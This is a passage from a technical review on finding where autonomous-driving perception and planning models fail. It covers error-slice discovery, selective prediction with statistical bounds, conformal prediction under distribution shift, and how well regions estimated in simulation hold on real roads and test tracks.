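The program alternates between two calculations. It first works out how strongly each image belongs to each group. Suppose a classifier has labelled an image of a pedestrian "no pedestrian", and there are two groups:

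| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Density at this image's vector | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share whose true label is "pedestrian" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share with the prediction "no pedestrian" | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If γ is 0, only the first two rows count. The products are 0.18 for A and 0.03 for B, so the image belongs to B with a weight of 0.03/0.21, or 14%. If γ is 1, the products become 0.045 and 0.0216, and the weight rises to 32%. If γ is 2, the weight is 58%. A higher γ therefore groups images with the same kind of error, even if they look less alike.

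The program then recalculates each group's size, centre, spread, labels and predictions, counting each image in proportion to its weight. It repeats both calculations until the fit stops improving. The groups whose labels and predictions differ most are the candidate slices.

To describe a slice, Domino averages its image vectors and subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class. For a slice of pedestrians, this removes what all pedestrian images share and leaves what distinguishes the slice, perhaps rain or darkness. CLIP also turns text into vectors, so Domino can compare the result with the vectors of thousands of candidate phrases and return the closest phrase.

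An earlier method, Spotlight, searches the tested model's own internal vectors and gives no descriptions. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared such vectors with CLIP's on natural images, using the same grouping method for both. For trained classifiers, CLIP's vectors were nearly 15 percentage points better at ranking images from the true slice first. *CB-SLICE* (2026) fits a mixture model to scores for named concepts, which makes the groups easier to interpret.

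### Recovering slices planted beforehand

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and check whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this by making a subclass rare in the training data, making the label correlate with an irrelevant attribute, or giving a subclass many wrong labels. They created 1,235 such cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They searched for slices in one set of data and scored the results on another.

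Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. On natural images, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the weakness was planted.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) improved on these results with a method called MCSD. It links each image to its nearest neighbours, then selects a group of limited size whose images have high losses and many links to one another. The table gives the share of each method's ten top-ranked images that belonged to the planted slice, averaged over many cases.

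| Planted weakness | Spotlight | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 28.7% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Misleading correlation | 32.3% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Wrong labels | 43.2% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Ten correct images can show an engineer what is wrong, but they are not enough to draw a boundary, because a method can rank ten images correctly and still miss most of the slice.

### Object detectors on driving data

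Domino was built for classifiers, whereas MCSD requires only a loss for each image and so also works for object detectors. Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to a YOLOv7 detector on BDD100K and measured average precision, which combines missed and false detections and is 100% for a perfect detector. It was 53.8% in the pedestrian slice, compared with 71.4% for pedestrians overall, and 57.3% in the traffic light slice, compared with 69.2% for traffic lights overall. The sampled images from both slices were all taken at night, but the images with the highest losses had hardly any pattern in common.

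Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to propose attributes and label cars and pedestrians in KITTI, another driving dataset. They then searched combinations of three attributes for slices in which a detector placed its boxes much less accurately than average. Four detectors each had between 2,014 and 4,808 such slices. No manufacturer could write thousands of exclusions into a usable ODD. The criterion for selecting slices also did not correct for the number of combinations tried.

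The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors. Chen and colleagues attribute this overlap to difficulties inherent in the task. If they are right, switching to another camera-based detector would remove few of the exclusions, and a second one running alongside the first would be a poor backup.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to find fewer, more specific slices. A language model proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the condition, and the program keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. For comparison, three experts defined 21 detection slices from real errors in everyday photographs, KITTI and images of faces. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching images to these slices and to 21 similar ones for segmentation.

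GH-ESD reported 102 slices, which covered 90% of the experts' slices, and 74% of the reported slices matched an expert slice. HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices, which covered 71% of the experts' slices, and 36% of the reported slices matched. The language model that judged the matches had also proposed GH-ESD's conditions, which favoured GH-ESD. The benchmark was also easier than real data, because Zhang and colleagues had replaced all errors outside the experts' slices with correct answers.

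GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend, and was inconclusive on cars hidden by trees because there were too few examples. Neither result shows that the detector is reliable in those conditions.

### Incoherent groups, wrong captions and slices that vanish

On the celebrity photographs, Domino put 64% of the classifier's misses into its top slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues thought one concept was unlikely to explain so many errors. The captions did not help. One was "a photo of the vocalist person", although many of the errors involved hats. Chen and colleagues cite nonsensical captions from earlier methods, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". A caption is only the nearest phrase in a list, so engineers should test it by collecting new images that fit it and measuring the error rate again.

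Some slices with high failure rates will not have them when tested on new data. Suppose a program examines 1,000 slices of 50 cases each, and every slice has a true failure rate of 2%. By chance, about 18 slices will have at least four failures, a measured rate of 8% or more. On new data, those 18 slices would average 2%.

Choosing a slice's limits after seeing the errors has a similar effect. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an interactive tool for finding slices. An expert using it wondered whether snow harmed a car detector, searched for "Car in the snow weather", and adjusted a slider to obtain a slice with five false detections and eight missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 imply only three correct detections. This is a good reason to collect more images of snow, but not enough evidence to exclude snow from the operating domain. After examining a different slice, the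 same expert concluded that mislabelled data needed fixing.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic way to test a suspicion, in which a language model labels the whole dataset by any criterion the user writes. Choosing the criterion before looking at the errors would avoid the slider problem.

All these methods can find only weaknesses that appear in the data. Chen and colleagues tried to predict further weak slices by replacing one attribute value in a known weak slice with a similar one. A YOLOv8 detector's performance was 64.6% lower on the predicted slices than overall, so such predictions can help a team decide what to test next. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that searching for slices can give a false sense of security, because the model may be failing in slices the search missed.

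### Excluding, repairing or documenting a slice

Once fresh data confirm that the model performs poorly in a slice, the team can exclude that slice from the domain. In the example, excluding rain at dusk removes 2% of the cases and lowers the overall miss rate from 1.5% to 1.1%. The vehicle can apply this exclusion with a clock and a rain sensor. If it recognised only 80% of these situations, it would still drive in the other 20%, where the miss rate might be one in five.

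The vehicle cannot apply an exclusion such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" in the same way, because it would first have to notice the bicycle that its detector misses. A separate monitor might recognise some of these scenes. Otherwise, the team must exclude a broader condition that the vehicle can recognise, such as streets with heavy bicycle traffic, and accept many false exclusions. An operator also cannot exclude pedestrians with dark skin from a public road. If the weakness found on Cityscapes is real, the manufacturer has to repair the model or keep the vehicle away from all pedestrians.

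Repair usually means retraining with more examples from the slice or giving its existing examples more weight. Chen and colleagues added 500 images chosen from a detector's worst slices, which raised its mean average precision from 0.651 to 0.683. Adding 500 random images raised it only to 0.655. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight to training images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining.

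Both results are averages over much more than the repaired slices, so those slices need new tests. In the example, if the model misses nothing in 59 new cases of rain at dusk, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate there is below 5%. The team must also retest the rest of the region, because retraining can change the model's errors anywhere.

The team can also leave the slice in the domain and document the risk. A pointwise limit on the detector rules this out, but an average limit may allow it. A limit on the whole vehicle may also allow it if the radar detects the pedestrians that the camera misses. If the team keeps the slice, it should also document how often the condition occurs, since the average depends on it.

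## Accepting only reliable predictions, with statistical guarantees

A team can exclude rain at dusk from the domain because a clock and a rain sensor can identify it. Many failures can't be tied to conditions that are so easy to identify, and for those the team can have the system accept or reject each prediction individually. In selective prediction, the system uses a model's prediction only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Otherwise the model abstains, and a driver, another system or a fallback manoeuvre takes over.

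Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair: a model f and a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the model may act on input x and 0 if it must abstain. Two numbers measure how well the pair works:

acceptance rate = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that the model gets wrong. A model that accepts 800 of 1,000 images and gets 8 of them wrong has an acceptance rate of 80% and a selective risk of 1%. The selective risk doesn't include errors the model would have made on the 200 rejected images.

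The score usually depends on the camera image, so the accepted inputs don't correspond to conditions that a manufacturer could write into an ODD. But a team can also compute the score from the recorded conditions alone, for example as a surrogate model's predicted failure probability. The accepted conditions then form an inferred domain. A limit on selective risk applies to the average risk over that domain, so the risk under particular conditions can still exceed it.

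### Fewer errors for fewer answers

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They scored each prediction by the highest probability the network assigned to any class. They set thresholds on about 5,000 images and measured the results on another 5,000.

| Target for selective risk | Error among accepted test images | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
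| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 4% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 5.72% | 97.8% |
| No threshold | about 6.5% | 100% |

In the first row, the error rate falls to about one-seventh of the original, but the classifier abstains on more than a fifth of the images. How many images it must reject to reach a given error rate depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, a larger collection, with 60% of images accepted, the error rate was 10% with the same score and more than 20% with another score, which measures how much the answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) later trained the classifier and the selection function together and obtained a better trade-off between error and abstention.

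### Certifying a threshold on held-out data

A threshold that a team picks for its low measured error may, like a leaf or a slice, owe that result to chance. The 2017 method corrects for this. It sorts the calibration images by confidence and runs a binary search for the loosest acceptable threshold. At each step it counts the k errors among the n accepted images and solves

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

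for the upper bound b, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n, the sum runs from j = 0 to k, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound is too low. With no errors, this is the formula that the uncertainty wrapper uses in each leaf. If b is below the target, the search tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 images the search takes 13 steps, so each step may use only one-thirteenth of the total allowance, which Geifman and El-Yaniv set at 0.1%.

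The reported bounds seem too tight for this formula. For the 1% target, there were about 31 errors among the 3,911 accepted calibration images. The formula then gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. The error measured on separate test images was 0.92%, but this doesn't establish with 99.9% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test starts from the hypothesis that the selective risk at one threshold exceeds the target. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the target, and a small p-value certifies the threshold. Suppose a team has 1,000 calibration images, sets a target of 5%, and allows a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold.

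| Threshold | Accepted images | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 12 (3.0%) | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 600 | 27 (4.5%) | 0.33 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by three, so only the threshold of 0.95 passes. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, gives each test the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. The team must fix the order before looking at the calibration data. This procedure certifies 0.95 and 0.90, which raises the acceptance rate from 20% to 40%. Neither procedure certifies 0.80, although the measured error at that threshold is below the target.

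Sometimes no threshold passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar search over a preset grid that returns no threshold in that case. For an operating domain, this would mean the team has no evidence for any domain at the chosen limit.

A certified selective risk doesn't guarantee a useful acceptance rate. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network is perfectly safe behind a monitor that lets nothing through. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that existing methods maximise or report the acceptance rate but do not guarantee it together with the selective risk. Learn then Test can come close to this joint guarantee because it can test two limits at once. In one experiment, Angelopoulos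 and colleagues required the system to reject at most 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and to omit the true label from its answer for at most 1% of the images it accepted. Both limits held together with 90% confidence, but the second was easier to meet because the system could answer with several labels.

### Split conformal prediction

A system can attach to each prediction a region that probably contains the true outcome, instead of accepting or rejecting the prediction. Split conformal prediction does this for any model. For example, if a model predicts where the car ahead will be in two seconds, the team might allow the region to miss the car's true position up to 10% of the time.

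1. The team trains the model and sets aside 499 recorded cases that it did not use for training.
2. For each of these cases it computes a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. Here the score is the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of scores, α is the error budget and the brackets mean rounding up. This is 500 × 0.9 = 450, so the threshold is the 450th smallest score, say 1.2 metres.
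4. For each new case, it draws a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres around the predicted position.

Including the new case, there are 500 scores. If they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 500. The actual position lies inside the circle if that rank is 450 or lower, so the probability that it lies inside is 450/500, or 90%.

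A new case from the same source is guaranteed to fall inside its region with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any model as long as the cases are exchangeable, as independent draws from one unchanging source are, but a poor model produces large regions. A better score can shrink them. In object detection tests, *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) reports cutting interval width from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% level.

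The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of the true rate for a single set. With 499 scores, the rate usually lies between about 87% and 93%, and a team that calibrates once has about an even chance of reaching 90%. A team that wants 95% confidence of reaching 90% with its own calibration set must use a stricter threshold. With 1,000 scores, that threshold is roughly the 94th percentile instead of the 90th, according to one of the formulas in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026).

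The vehicle needs a rule for when to act on a conformal region, and the region's error guarantee may not hold for the cases that rule accepts. Suppose the vehicle proceeds only when the region stays clear of its planned path, which happens half the time. The 10% error limit applies to all cases, so if every miss fell in the half where the vehicle proceeds, up to 20% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. A team that wants to limit errors among accepted cases has to certify the selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases.

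Conformal risk control extends the method from a yes-or-no miss to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of objects that a detector misses in an image. The loss must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The team chooses the least cautious setting for which

n/(n + 1) · (average calibration loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 128 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average calibration loss must be at most about 19.4%. The expected loss on a new exchangeable image is then at most 20%. This method does not fit selective risk, which can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. If a stricter threshold removes mostly correct answers, errors make up a larger share of the rest. Learn then Test does not require the risk to fall as the threshold becomes stricter.

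The definition of the loss matters as much as the budget. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) applies conformal risk control to route planning for damaged robots and assigns zero loss whenever the robot uses its fallback. With a 5% budget, a robot could use its fallback on 90% of its missions, choose an impassable route on half of the rest, and still satisfy the guarantee.

### A budget for false exclusions does not limit false inclusions

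Conformal methods can also be used to decide whether to accept an input, as in the kernel-based ODD of Christensen and colleagues. Their method uses a clean calibration set to choose a threshold on an unfamiliarity score, and the system rejects inputs that score above it. If the allowed false-rejection rate is 10%, the system rejects at most 10% of future clean inputs on average.

If a team calibrates only on conditions that its vehicle handled reliably, the budget limits how often the system rejects reliable conditions. But the calibration set contains no unreliable conditions, so it can't show how many of those the system will accept. In the extreme case where the score is a random number, a system with a 10% budget rejects 10% of the reliable conditions, as the guarantee allows, and accepts 90% of the unreliable ones.

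Real scores do better, but the guarantee does not control how much better. Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a filter for abusive online comments so that it would flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. It caught 70% of the abusive comments.

To limit false inclusions in the same way, the team must calibrate on failures and choose a threshold that at most 10% of them would pass. If the vehicle fails once in 1,000 tests, collecting 499 failures takes about half a million tests. The team can't use failures found by searching for the performance boundary instead, because they aren't a random sample.

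### Ninety percent overall and half in fog

The guarantee averages over conditions as well. Suppose fog makes up 5% of driving, and the regions contain the truth only 50% of the time in fog. If they contain it 92.1% of the time in all other conditions, the overall rate is

0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.921 = 0.90

and the guarantee holds. It would still hold if the regions failed every time in fog, provided that the rate elsewhere was 94.7%.

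*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) sets out a theorem, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that rules out a useful 90% guarantee at every exact condition without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees 90% at almost every condition, whatever the distribution of the data, its prediction regions must have infinite expected size at almost every condition that has zero probability, such as any exact value of a continuous attribute. No calibration set contains a second case at precisely 61.372 km/h, and without further assumptions the model's errors could jump at that speed. A surrogate such as a Gaussian process avoids the theorem by assuming that neighbouring conditions behave alike, so its conclusions depend on that assumption.

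Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. A simple way to meet it is to reduce the allowed overall error rate to 10% × 5% = 0.5%. Even if all the errors then fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 10%. With 499 scores, the threshold moves from the 450th smallest score to the 498th, which can make the regions much larger. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must hold for every conceivable group of that size.

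If the team names groups in advance, such as fog, rain and clear weather, it can calibrate each one separately and obtain a 90% guarantee within each. A group needs at least 9 calibration cases for an error budget of 10%, and at least 99 for a budget of 1%; otherwise the threshold is infinite. The vehicle must also be able to detect which group applies. The guarantee within fog is still only an average over foggy cases.

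Bensalem and colleagues propose deriving the groups from the network's internal responses. Their monitor clusters these responses into boxes and calculates an error bound for each box from the recorded cases inside it. A second bound limits how often the monitor wrongly judges whether an input belongs to one of the confirmed boxes. They leave combining the two bounds into one guarantee to future work.

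### One detector in fog and at night

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how much a separate threshold for each condition helps. They used an unchanged YOLOv8x, a standard object detector that proposes many boxes in each image, and kept the boxes whose scores passed the threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer objects but raises more false alarms. They set the threshold by conformal risk control to keep the average share of objects missed per image at or below 20%.

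On DAWN, a set of real traffic images in bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. Its miss rate in fog exceeded the allowed limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

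Results were much worse at night. On BDD100K, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when its threshold was calibrated on clear days. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the allowed limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A vehicle that brakes for even a small share of these cannot drive normally. Although the guarantee holds at night with separate thresholds, a team defining this detector's operating domain would have good reason to exclude night driving.

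The detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects even at the lowest score it could report, so no threshold can meet a missed-object budget below that level. Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to recognise the weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not isolate fog.

They therefore propose a rule that needs no weather label. It estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object and keeps the box if

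p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

where λ is the number of false alarms that the user will accept to avoid one missed object. With λ = 10, the system keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. The estimates were accurate on BDD100K, the source of the training images. In DAWN fog, about 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% limit were real, so the rule discarded boxes there that it should have kept. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee for each condition, which would again require a way to identify the condition.

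### Dependent frames and changing weather

Driving data are rarely exchangeable, because consecutive frames resemble one another. At ten frames per second, 500 frames cover only 50 seconds of one drive. One remedy is to treat each drive as a single case and use its largest error as the score. The guarantee then applies to entire drives, but 499 calibration scores require 499 drives.

Weather changes the mix of conditions too. If the team knows the new mix, it can use weighted conformal prediction, which weights each calibration score by its condition's new frequency divided by its old one. Suppose fog made up 5% of the calibration cases and makes up 20% of driving in a new city. Each fog score gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and every other score gets 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. Weighting makes the true rate vary more from one calibration set to another, because the 499 weighted scores carry about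 as much information as 340 unweighted ones.

The weights correct only for how often each condition occurs. They don't help if fog in the new city is denser and the "fog" label therefore goes with larger errors. They also don't help with snow if the calibration set has none, because there are no snow scores to weight.

If the mix is unknown, the team can prepare for the worst condition. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this with varying mixtures of 26 domains. The ordinary method missed its target in some mixtures. The worst-case method met the target in all of them but was far more cautious than necessary. Methods that adjusted to the mixture also met the target, with less excess caution.

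For gradual change, the team can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates state a bound for this approach: the rate is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ εᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i, and εᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the conditions that produced it differ from the present ones. If every εᵢ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee drops to about 80%. In practice nobody knows these distances, so the team has a sensible method but no number to put before a regulator.

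Adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) includes in its experiments on adaptive cruise control, changes the working budget after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last region missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working budget by 0.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1. Ten misses in a row on entering a fog bank reduce it from 10% to 1%, so the regions grow. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of conditions, even if the data are not exchangeable. But this guarantee does not cover any particular moment, and the regions grow only after misses have occurred. The system must also learn soon after each prediction whether it was right. It can check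 a predicted position two seconds later, but it may never discover that it overlooked a pedestrian.

Another approach assumes a limit on how much the scores change under new conditions. *A Unified Perspective* proves that if each score shifts by at most η, adding η to a suitably strict threshold preserves the guarantee. For example, if the error can grow by half a metre, a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres becomes one with a radius of 1.7 metres. *When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes a similar limit, for safe motion planning, on the distance between the old and new distributions of scores. The team has to justify the limit for conditions it has not recorded.

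A shift can also make the regions too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated trajectory predictions on cases from the nuScenes driving dataset with speeds below 5 metres per second. The regions contained the truth in 89.7% of new slow cases and 99.8% of faster ones, against a target of 90%. Slow and fast traffic are not exchangeable, so nothing guaranteed that coverage would rise rather than fall, though the paper treats the result as evidence of robustness. Regions this cautious may also make a vehicle brake for empty space.

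The vehicle itself can cause a distribution shift. If large prediction regions make it keep a greater distance, other drivers may cut in more often, and the calibration data contain no such behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes recalibrating on the new interactions, deploying the updated controller, and repeating until the regions stop changing.

### When the system rejects a plan and still crashes

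*CoSel* (2026) applies selection to planning in simulated traffic. The program predicts the collision risk of several candidate paths and overrides the planner's choice if its risk exceeds 0.3. This limit came from 53 validation scenarios and has no statistical guarantee. In the main test, the planner's choice was within the limit at 79% of decision steps, which corresponds to the acceptance rate. In control scenarios, selection increased the average route time from 30.7 to 33.3 seconds.

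The car still had 31 collisions with other road users. In 27 of them, the planner's choice had exceeded the limit in the last three seconds before the collision, so the program had already intervened. In the other four, three of which were with pedestrians, the predicted risk never rose above 0.24. Those four are errors among accepted plans, the kind of error a certified threshold is meant to limit. The 27 do not count towards selective risk, which excludes whatever happens after the system rejects a plan.

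## Whether a region estimated in simulation holds on real roads

Statistical guarantees cover new cases from the same source as the calibration data. Most tests that locate a performance boundary run in simulation, so the resulting region describes where the vehicle works in the simulator. The boundary may lie elsewhere on real roads.

### How simulation moves the boundary

Learned perception is sensitive to how a simulator renders sensor data. If simulated rain barely blurs the camera image, the detector will find pedestrians in conditions where it would miss them on a real road, and the estimated region will wrongly include those conditions. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that practitioners said a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but not for testing perception.

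Errors in how the simulator models vehicle dynamics matter too. Suppose a car detects an obstacle 25 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop in time from 72 km/h if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, as in the simulator, but from no more than 67 km/h if it brakes at only 7 on the road.

Simulated road users may also behave differently from real ones. Real drivers often slow down to let a car merge. If simulated drivers never do, merging looks harder than it is, and the region may wrongly exclude dense traffic. The simulator's settings also determine how often conditions occur, including conditions that nobody records. If every simulated drive in rain takes place by day, the estimated failure probability for rain doesn't account for driving in rain at night.

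Some of these errors shift the boundary by about the same amount everywhere, while others change its shape. For example, a vehicle might be reliable up to 60 km/h on dry roads and up to 30 km/h in heavy rain. If a simulator puts these limits at 65 and 35 km/h, the boundary has shifted, and a team that measures the dry limit on a test track will discover the error and can subtract 5 km/h throughout. If the simulator puts the limits at 60 and 50 km/h, the boundary has changed shape, and the team would find no error in the same track test even though the region wrongly includes heavy rain between 30 and 50 km/h.

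### Replaying simulated cases on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car running Apollo in a simulated copy of a Californian test track and then on the track itself. The car turned right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a test as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

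The researchers ran 1,294 simulated tests, drawn evenly from the possible delays, distances and pauses, and about 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven cases and ran each two to five times on the track, using a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases (3 cases) | 10 | 1 |
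| Safe, and surrounded by safe cases (2 cases) | 5 | 0 |

Simulation was useful for finding dangerous cases. But with one unsafe run in 15, the failure probability could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent.

In the unsafe run in the second row, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One of the cases surrounded by safe cases had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 metres, but stayed safe on the track. A large simulated distance therefore did not ensure safety here, and closeness to failing cases in the attribute space was a better indicator of risk.

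Results on the track also varied, with the smallest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five runs of one case. Staff started the dummy by hand after a countdown, which explains some of the variation. But when Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs using the recorded timings, the paths still differed, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. They suspect that the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope precisely. They concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

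The dummy followed the same script as the simulated pedestrian, so the comparison tests sensing and vehicle dynamics, but not whether or how often real pedestrians hesitate in this way.

### The same tests in two simulators

Comparing two simulators can show how much a region's boundary depends on the choice of simulator, though not which simulator is closer to reality. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using nearly identical scenes with a straight road and one crossing pedestrian. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position to find dangerous tests. It produced 400 tests in each simulator, which the researchers then ran in the other. A test counted as a violation if the system had not detected the pedestrian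 and the car hit or nearly hit them.

| Result in the first simulator | Number of tests | Violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| No violation in PreScan | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Violation in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| No violation in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 |

Violations occurred only in PreScan for 151 tests and only in Pro-SiVIC for 62. Neither failure region contains the other, so the boundaries differ in shape and PreScan is not simply stricter than Pro-SiVIC.

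The decision trees that Borg and colleagues fitted to the results also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, the first split was at a car speed of 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations involved a pedestrian walking faster than 1.17 metres per second within a particular range of directions. The trees partly reflect which scenarios each search sampled, so the repeated tests are better evidence. The only rule that held in both simulators was that every test with a car speed above 72 km/h was a violation.

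Many differences between the two simulators came from motion rather than detection. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. A search is designed to find the worst results a simulator can produce, so some of the failures it finds may occur only in that simulator.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) predicted a lane-keeping model's failures better by combining the results of two simulators than by using either alone. However, those failures occurred in a third simulation, a digital copy of a small car, so the result does not establish that when two simulators agree, their predictions hold on real roads.

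### Small cars on real and virtual tracks

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car, which can fail without hurting anyone, with a simulated copy. Three lane-keeping networks drove both cars while a program disturbed their camera images with 19 effects, such as fog, blur and changed brightness, at five strengths each. Of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, 58% had equally severe results in both settings, 27% were worse for the physical car and 15% were worse in simulation.

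The car stayed on the track for the whole lap in 18 of 45 simulated tests with altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, but in only 7 of 45 physical ones. With reduced image resolution, it did so in 30 simulated tests and 35 physical ones. A region estimated from the simulation would therefore include far too wide a range of brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and slightly too narrow a range of resolution. Part of the difference may come from the networks, because Stocco and colleagues trained separate versions on simulated and real images.

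Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulation, real-world testing and two intermediate methods. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves but its driving system receives simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality testing, a program inserts virtual objects into the real sensor data. They tested two driving systems, a network that steers from camera images and a system that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. The table gives the number of failed runs.

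| System and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, the simulator underestimated how well one system would drive and overestimated the other. Correcting the estimated region with measurements from one driving system may therefore make it less accurate for another. When the researchers gave the second system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its failures came from perception.

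The simulated dynamics also had errors, with the car's turning radius 45% too small for left turns and 14% too small for right turns. An error like this changes the boundary's shape if the domain includes curves in both directions.

A simulation can produce the same number of failures as real tests without reproducing the same failures. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures happened in different places from the real ones. To catch such differences, *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robot tests, compares the type of failure and the stage of the task where it occurs.

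### Neural rendering and learned world models

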